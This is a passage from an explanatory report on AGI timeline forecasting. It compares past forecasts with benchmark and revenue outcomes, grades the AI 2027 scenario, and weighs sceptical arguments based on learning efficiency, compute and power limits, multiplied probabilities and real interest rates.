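| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
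| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were more optimistic than most people's. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030.

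He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also expected low test scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when steady progress tends to multiply them. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every few months reaches 32% after four doublings. Someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4% and expected two more points each time would have predicted 10%.

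Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. That was slightly later than the 2023 survey's estimate of 27 years, or 2050, reported in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The LEAP experts came closer in 2025, with a 60% chance by 2040, though their question also counted AI substantially helping a human solver.

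Other forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. So progress was faster than expected on tests and in sales, but not in the wider economy.

The results in Todd's comparison are not all independent. A forecaster who underestimated how fast models were improving would also have underestimated mathematics scores, programming scores and time horizons, so several misses in the same direction may come from a single mistake. Todd also scored only a selection of forecasts, including his own, although he acknowledges that his own did badly.

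Another group predicted AI test scores much better. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, many early in their AI careers, to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
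| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The 421 people surveyed were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, even though the best score was only 2% when the survey opened. Todd's forecast for the following year was much lower, although he made it several months later and had more information. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task by 2030, yet the group underestimated revenue by nearly half. Several said they expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

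### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it describes events from mid-2025 onwards in detail and with many numbers. Its lead authors grade it by estimating how fast real events are moving compared with the scenario. If something takes 16 months instead of the scenario's 12, reality is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July, when more data had come in, and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding at the start of 2027 to superintelligence by the end of that year, about 21 and 33 months after publication. The table lengthens those periods to match each estimated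 pace.

| Pace | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

A constant pace is a strong assumption. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. When they allowed for this in February, their estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of late 2027 to mid-2029.

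The overall pace averages very different results. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% in that period. Time horizons were growing at either 104% or 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on which of two curves is used, because the graph originally published contained an error. The overall pace given in February was 65%, which is an average across categories, and averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

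The authors' judgements about the story itself are harder to check. They rate its claim that AIs in 2025 "function more like employees" as fairly accurate. But OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman similarly predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and the AI Forecast Ledger counts his prediction as a failure. Some parts of the scenario clearly haven't happened. By August 2026 China had not merged its leading AI projects, and the share of Americans who considered AI a top national problem had hardly moved.

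*AI 2027* used the year its team thought most likely, but the team's median forecasts were later, so progress somewhat slower than the scenario was to be expected. At 75% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2028. The scenario could therefore be a year too early and still be much closer than most expert forecasts.

An important measure in *AI 2027* is how much AI speeds up research. Lifland and Kokotajlo had previously found that this speed-up was smaller than the scenario predicted, but in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead of schedule. This result shouldn't replace the earlier grades, because it depends on the estimates whose weaknesses are described above, while those grades used many separate measures.

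### What accurate benchmark forecasts reveal about AGI

A forecast of AGI depends on how fast AI's measured abilities improve and how much more than high benchmark scores AGI would require. Only the first can be checked against benchmark results. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as an example of people who disagree mostly about the second. Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly and still put AGI decades away, because he thinks benchmarks leave out much of what a worker does.

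In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but by a margin too small to mean much. The results therefore give little reason to become more or less confident in either view.

The revenue figures are more helpful than test scores because customers pay for work they find useful. Both revenue and measured ability grew faster than most people expected, which is some evidence against the idea that AI is improving only on tests. But companies can earn a great deal from AI that speeds up workers without replacing them, so high revenue is also compatible with AGI arriving late.

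AI systems have become good forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes systems that guide a standard model through a long research process before it gives a probability. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and Alexander believes the claim. He also notes that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AIs would pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

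Such a system may still not forecast AGI better than people can. One of the main tests, ForecastBench, compares AIs with human forecasts collected in 2024. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters object that the test has many questions on data-rich topics such as weather and finance, and that AIs get several attempts. They think AIs are weaker at geopolitical questions, where data is scarce and context matters. Questions about AGI are more like those, and there are no past arrivals of AGI for people or AIs to practise on.

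### Whether forecasts that keep moving reveal a bias

In successive AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for AI that could do every task was 2061, then 2060, then 2047. The median forecast on Metaculus went from 50 years away in 2020 to about seven in February 2026. Readers may be tempted to assume that forecasts will keep moving earlier, and so to choose an earlier date now.

A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040 might think that next year's evidence is equally likely to move them to 60% or to 20%, which average 40%. But if they expect to be at 50% on average next year, they should say 50% now. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) applies this rule to its author's forecast, which he suspected would soon move earlier.

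The same article shows that forecasts have moved both earlier and later. It follows named forecasters who gave at least two dates using similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved later, and only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved earlier. When the AI Futures Project announced its own change that April, it reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions".

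Even a long run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that a forecaster is biased. Suppose a careful forecaster in 2024 thought there was a one in four chance that the new, faster trend would last. If it did last, each new model would be further evidence for it, and the forecaster would move their AGI date earlier several times without having made a mistake. Many forecasters revising in the same direction isn't much stronger evidence of bias, because they are all watching the same models.

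But a median date should move later if nothing surprising happens. Someone who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year, and a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, will move their median one year later for each year that passes without it. So when a median stays the same or moves earlier, the forecaster has usually learned something that made AGI seem closer. The AI Impacts median hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the median wait fell from 45 years to 38.

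*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another possibility, that the fall to 2047 reflects the old habit of putting AGI 15 to 25 years away. The date researchers gave in 2023 was 24 years away, and so was the LEAP experts' conditional median in 2026. But the date researchers gave in 2016 was 45 years away, well outside that range, so the habit can't explain why the forecasts moved, though it may have influenced where they ended up.

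The evidence of bias is better for short-term forecasts of what AI can do. In 2022, researchers expected AI to start writing simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users in an earlier tournament had also underestimated benchmark progress, but had overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones from the 2016 AI Impacts survey and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right", although AI still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds as well as people.

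Anyone forecasting a benchmark should therefore probably predict higher scores than feels natural. How much to correct AGI forecasts in the same way depends on how closely AGI resembles a benchmark. FrontierMath scores reached the level Todd expected in about a quarter of the time he had allowed. If the LEAP experts' 24-year estimate were too long by the same factor, AGI would arrive in about 2032. If AGI depends more on the things forecasters judged correctly, such as how slowly the economy changes, their date doesn't need this correction.

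Some forecasters may now be overcorrecting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the changes after METR's study were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was going. He also worries that people have started to expect superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

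## Sceptical arguments about missing abilities and limited inputs

Some researchers expect AI test scores to keep rising but still doubt that AGI is near. One reason is that people learn and work in ways that current AI can't. Another is that AI has improved by using ever more chips, electricity and money, and companies can't keep increasing these so quickly after about 2030. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. Both reasons for doubt are mostly about speed.

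### The argument from missing abilities

Companies now train models to predict text and then improve them with reinforcement learning. The first sceptical argument has three premises:

1. AGI must be able to learn on the job, learn from few examples, predict what will happen in the physical world and work reliably.
2. Current methods don't produce these abilities, and more data and computing power won't change that.
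3. Finding methods that do produce them will take many years.

Sceptics give most of their evidence for the second premise, but when AGI arrives depends just as much on the third, because researchers might take thirty years to find a better method or might publish one next spring.

The best-known survey on the subject also leaves the third premise open. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question did not cover when AGI might arrive by other means. Kokotajlo could have given the same answer, since he expects automated researchers to find whatever is missing. It is also unclear what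 counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old, and respondents who were thinking of larger networks and more text may have been right about those but underestimated what companies would do next.

### What current models lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of data. A typical model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. That is nearly all the public text on the internet, and at three bytes per token, LeCun rounds it to about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second, which gives a total of 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore already received as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level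 AI (IT之家, 30 November 2026).

LeCun also points to what machines still can't do. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that does new tasks without training, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He wants to build "world models", which would learn physical laws and predict the results of actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to do this at his own company, AMI, so he has a financial interest in language models being a dead end.

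Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that models learn to predict what a person would say next rather than what the world will do next. He also objects that they learn nothing while people are using them, so the computing power used to run them doesn't improve them. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a summary of Patel's 2025 essay, adds that the supply of human data can't grow along with computing power. Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning differ only in degree, and that imitating text gives a model a useful start, much as fossil fuels were a necessary step in industrial development.

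François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If he is right, a high score on a familiar kind of task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can get it by adding enough training data. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to the *Nature* paper on AGI, has argued for years that neural networks fail unpredictably when a situation differs from their training, which would make them poor substitutes for a competent colleague.

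People who helped build the technology have made similar criticisms. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A month earlier, according to Simon Willison's weblog, Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, said agents might need a decade to become good enough to work like an employee or intern. Karpathy called the remaining problems tractable but difficult.

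### How inefficiently models learn

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates the difference in learning efficiency between people and AI models. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has received 100,000 times as much language as a person.

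Patel's comparison conflicts with LeCun's because LeCun counts what a child sees, and so finds that the child has as much data as the model. Patel estimates that including the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still far below a model's. He also notes that people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent. If LeCun is right, models need video and other experience of the physical world, whereas if Patel is right, they need a better way of learning from whatever data they have.

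Larger networks learn more from each example, so perhaps a big enough one would learn as efficiently as a person. Patel rules this out using the scaling law from the Chinchilla research, which gives a model's prediction error as

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the size of the network, D is the amount of data, and E, A and B are constants. When a company divides its computing power between size and data in the best way, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the data term. An infinitely large network would make the size term zero, so the data term could rise by 82% and the error would stay the same. The company could then use about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). That hardly reduces a 100,000-fold gap, so matching human efficiency would require a different method of learning.

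Inefficient learning doesn't always matter. A company pays for training once and then uses the result in billions of sessions, so it can spend heavily on practice at common tasks. Inefficiency matters more when practice is slow or data is scarce. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel gives the example of using a computer. AI has improved at this more slowly than at programming, even though a program can easily check whether an online order went through. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task in identical surroundings, but Amazon would block a thousand bots that tried the same purchase. Companies can get round this by building replicas of popular websites. But they can't replay an election, a lawsuit or the growth of a business thousands of times, and each takes months or years to produce an outcome.

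### How the predictions have turned out

Some early claims about missing abilities were wrong. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he believed no text explains this. GPT-3.5 could answer questions about such cases the same year. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", shortly before several years of rapid progress.

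Mathematics has produced the most striking results. About two years ago Patel asked Dario Amodei why models that knew so many fields never made discoveries by connecting ideas from them. Early in 2026, Epoch AI was still discussing with the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. In September OpenAI's AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November.

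These results refute the idea that systems trained on human writing can't make major discoveries, but they are weaker evidence about originality. Patel quotes Ord as observing that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. LeCun can also accept the results, because he thinks language models do well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he said this in Seoul in October, after the Navier–Stokes solution, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

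Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to Chollet's concern because the test's environments are unfamiliar. But Astra needed its earlier reasoning to get that score, so it was learning within a session without changing its weights. The table separates claims that events have contradicted from those that are still open.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't learn everyday physics from text | GPT-3.5 answered LeCun's example | Refuted for simple questions |
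| Models can't make major discoveries | Proofs of famous conjectures | Refuted where proofs can be checked |
| Models can't learn unfamiliar rules quickly | ARC-AGI-3 | Refuted for short exercises |
| Models can't learn a job over months | No model does this yet | True so far |
| Robots can't do new physical tasks without training | No robot does this yet | True so far |
| Models aren't reliable enough to be employees | None of six met Epoch AI's standard | True so far |
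| New methods will take many years to find | None | Untested |

The last claim, the argument's third premise, has drawn two kinds of reply. Some people think existing methods can imitate the missing abilities well enough. In a 2025 reply to Patel, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects expected models to get memory features and access to people's work records, which would give them the context that employees build up. He agreed that without these, language models had no hope of learning continually. Others think researchers will find new methods soon because so many of them are looking. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that companies could already build models that learn continually but have more profitable things to do. Another replied that nobody can turn a system that learned by imitation into a continual learner, because a continual learner needs the right training from the start.

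Lambert (2026) takes a moderate position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run huge numbers of chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, measures of coding speed could rise very quickly while the third premise remains true.

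### The argument from limited inputs

The second argument would apply even if current methods could eventually lead to AGI:

1. AI has improved largely because companies have increased the computing power for their biggest training runs about fourfold a year.
2. They can't continue this much beyond 2030, because they will run short of chips, electricity, money or data.
3. Better algorithms won't make up for the loss.

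In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel summarised his view of AGI timelines as "this decade or bust". By "bust" he meant only that if AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, its chance of arriving in any given year should then fall.

Electricity demand gives a rough idea of when growth in training compute must slow. The roughly 100,000 chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra need about 0.2 gigawatts, or about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. Suppose training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, chips do 40% more calculation per unit of electricity each year, and training runs take the same time. The power needed for the largest run would then grow 2.9-fold a year, reaching 13 gigawatts in 2030, 38 in 2031 and 109 in 2032.

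The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, an average of 114 gigawatts. By 2032, a single training run would need nearly that much power. Training for twice as long would delay the problem by only eight months.

Even the International Energy Agency's forecast requires data centres to double their electricity use. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and companies won't build all of them.

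Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. At the usual growth rate of fourfold a year, compute would increase about 16,000 times over those seven years. The estimate therefore also allows growth to continue at nearly the usual rate until about the end of the decade, but not indefinitely.

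The leading companies could grow faster than the total supply of AI computing power by taking a larger share of it. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that about a third of the AI computing power coming online this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their share can therefore triple at most, which is less than one year of fourfold growth. They may run short of money before they reach that limit. LeCun, who was raising $1 billion for his own company at the time, warned in June that AI companies face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*).

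### What slower growth would do to the date

Slower growth in compute would delay AGI, but the length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute (the product of the two) grows 12-fold, close to the 10.7-fold that Epoch AI measured. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year after 2030, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold. Assuming progress is proportional to the number of doublings in effective compute, each year would then bring about 60% as much progress as before. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, since researchers need chips for experiments. If their efficiency grew only 1.7-fold a year, each year would bring 38% as much progress as before.

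| Years still needed in 2030 at the old pace | If only compute slows | If algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 13.3 |

Someone who would have expected AGI at the end of 2033 should now expect it around the end of 2035 or 2038. This makes a date in the 2040s more plausible, but it doesn't rule out the 2030s.

Data is harder to include in such a calculation because companies can produce more of it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that losing the supply of human examples would slow every step of AI-driven research by roughly the same proportion. If each step takes 50% longer, the four doublings in the earlier example with r = 1.5 take 18, 13, 9 and 6 months instead of 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2, so progress still accelerates. The argument only works if the loop would have accelerated without the data shortage.

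Events up to 2026 can't settle whether growth will slow around 2030, but they count against some predictions of an earlier slowdown. In December 2025 Patel cited Ord's estimate that companies would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute for a gain comparable to one GPT generation. But growth in METR's time horizons had not slowed by November 2026. Either companies learned to use that compute better than Ord's estimate implied, or the gains came from elsewhere. METR also found that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which weakens the third premise. However, algorithms have so far improved while the supply of chips was growing rapidly, and nobody knows how quickly they would improve if the supply grew more slowly.

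### How Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel held versions of both sceptical arguments in 2025. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten, and their main problem was that they didn't improve. Human editors notice their mistakes and learn what an audience likes, but whatever a model picks up during a session is lost when the session ends. Patel compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil notes on what went wrong.

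He therefore thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In summer 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast.

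An *AI 2027* author replied in the comments that such learning had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because automated coders would speed up the research needed. Greenblatt thought the weakness was a matter of degree. Models already learn from success and failure in reinforcement learning, but they need more examples than people do and are worse at judging their own work. He expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

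Patel rejected this reasoning in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. People had failed for most of a century to find the algorithm for AGI, and he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would find it. AI companies were also paying experts to train models in skills such as using Excel, which he thought would be pointless if a model that could learn such skills by itself were close. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

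By June 2026 Patel was less sure. He still considered inefficient learning a fundamental weakness, but he left open whether AIs with this weakness could solve the remaining research problems. He also described a possible remedy, on-policy self-distillation. After an AI has worked on a project for a week, its developer trains the original model to make the same predictions without the record of that week as it made with it. This puts the lessons into the model's weights. Patel thought models might be learning from their work in this way or a similar one by the end of 2027.

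On 13 November he said that AI equal to the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away", and possibly only a couple of months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He had spent the months since then debating the question. Evidence of faster progress at Anthropic and OpenAI influenced him, but he gave particular weight to mathematics, where models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and one had solved a Millennium problem three years later.

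Patel argues that AI research suits these abilities even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mostly want a training method that works, even if nobody understands why. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Researchers had already found that attention, its central mechanism, helped networks handle long sequences. Finding a useful combination of known ideas takes persistence and broad knowledge, which current models have.

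Patel still makes his original complaint. On 24 November he said that current AIs were still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium problems but couldn't be his video editor. But he has changed his mind about how long this weakness will last. He now expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. After that, he expects models to be as generally capable as people.

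The mathematical results answer the general form of his December objection, because they show that a system that learns inefficiently can solve problems that defeated people for decades, but they don't show that it can discover a better way to learn. Researchers can repeat Patel's proposed test, mastering an unfamiliar video game, thousands of times. Testing whether an AI has learned a job over six months is much slower, and Patel argued in June that models struggle to improve at things they can't practise repeatedly. Simulated jobs would be quicker, but someone would still have to check that the skills carry over to real jobs.

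Another difficulty, according to Forethought, is that the first AIs to match human researchers will rely heavily on what people have written about transformers. If they discover a very different kind of system, they will have no textbooks, blog posts or code about it to learn from. AIs became strong at mathematics with a vast literature to learn from, so that strength is weaker evidence of how well they would work with unfamiliar methods.

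## Sceptical arguments from multiplied odds, market prices and slow adoption

Someone can believe that people will eventually overcome every obstacle to AGI and still think an early date very unlikely, because so many things have to go right in time. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a well-known argument of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They estimated the probability at 0.4%, far below the figure of about 4% by 2040 that Davidson's base-rate method gives to someone who knows nothing about recent AI.

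One reason is their strict definition of AGI, which required AI that could do nearly all human work, including physical work, for no more than people cost. They expected AI to become very powerful by 2043 and would have given a higher probability for a looser definition.

### From ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that must happen for AGI to arrive by 2043. They estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the probabilities.

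| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to match one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay AGI past 2043 | 70% | 0.7% |
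| Problems caused by AI don't | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.4% |

Several of these steps are unnecessary if AGI means AI that does nearly all cognitive work. Such a system doesn't need robots, and removing that step raises the product to 0.7%. A company could also have AGI before it was cheap to run and before anyone had enough chips to run it everywhere. Removing those two steps as well raises the product to 9%. Most of the improbability therefore comes from doubts about cost and manufacturing rather than about whether anyone will build AGI.

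The second step is also questionable. In an exchange with Sanders, a critic pointed out that people can learn to do research in about 20 years. An AI that learned no more efficiently than a person, but ran ten times faster, would need only two years. Dropping this step too gives a probability of 23%.

### Whether the probabilities are really conditional

Multiplying is valid only if each probability fully accounts for the earlier successes, which is hard to do. Suppose AGI requires five steps and is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it's hard, 30%. At the start each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 8%. The correct answer is 30%, because each success is evidence that AGI is easy, which raises the chances of the four later steps to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

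Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. They said their 46% estimate for chips and power assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and would otherwise have been much lower. If fast-learning AGI were already available for $25 an hour, investors would have an enormous incentive to build chip factories, and AI could help design them. Sanders and his critic agreed that they probably disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself.

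Some steps also overlap. Sanders explained that the 60% was for algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. Slow learning and high computing needs therefore count against AGI in the first step and again in the second and third.

Success at one step can also make up for failure at another. For example, algorithms that are ten times as efficient need a tenth as many chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average by requiring every number to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, but the actual chance is one half.

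Even without these objections, the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to every step, up to a maximum of 100%, raises it from 0.4% to 2.3%. Halving each step's chance of failure raises it to 12%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that getting above 10% required probabilities that felt unreasonably high, but after this halving the first five are only 80%, 70%, 58%, 80% and 73%. An optimist could also multiply the chances of failure instead. If four independent routes to AGI each had a 30% chance of working, there would be a 76% chance that at least one did.

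### How the steps look in 2026

Recent evidence bears most directly on the cost of running AGI, which had the lowest probability of the ten. The cost estimate depended on how much calculation a brain does, which the critic understood to be 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. A leading AI chip does very roughly 10¹⁵, so matching one person would take at least 100,000 chips, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. Yet companies now serve millions of users with models that can do expert work in mathematics and programming. AI that could do every job might still be expensive, but the cost estimate was far too high for these kinds of work.

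The same successes make the 60% estimate for the algorithms look low, although no model can yet learn a job over several months. Robotics gives the least reason to revise the estimates, since no robot can do new physical tasks without training.

The probability that an interruption delays AGI past 2043 depends on when the other steps are complete. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AGI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period, when even a short interruption could make it miss that date. If AI automates AI research in 2027, which Kokotajlo thinks is slightly more likely than not, a war could hold up the remaining work for several years without pushing AGI past 2043.

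### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Other sceptics look at market prices. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or who expect AI to kill everyone, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up.

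The standard formula for the real rate r is

r = ρ + θg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ is how strongly people prefer having things now rather than later, and θ is how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and g is 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%.

Now suppose AI may raise growth to 20% a year, starting five years from now. If the boom happens, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 30 cents today, because people will be much richer. If it doesn't, the dollar is worth 74 cents. An investor who gives the boom a 20% chance will pay the weighted average, 65 cents, which means a return of 4.3% a year. The table also shows the rate if the risk is instead that AI kills everyone within the ten years, which would make the future dollar worthless.

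| Chance that investors give it | Ten-year real rate, boom | Ten-year real rate, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 9.9% |

The economists' main evidence was that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. The academic version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), also tested the theory with surveys from many countries and found that expectations of faster growth do raise long-term real rates. It concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely for decades or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Anyone confident that markets are wrong could try to profit by betting that rates will rise.

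### What rates show now

Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Four days later, Lange (2026) gave a slightly higher figure in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. Ten-year yields had risen since late February, and Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that most of the increase was in real rates.

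The theory predicts this direction, but there are other explanations. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and concluded that much of the rise came from higher expected short-term rates. Investors might expect higher rates because they foresee an AI boom, expect the central bank to fight inflation, or see companies borrowing so much to build data centres.

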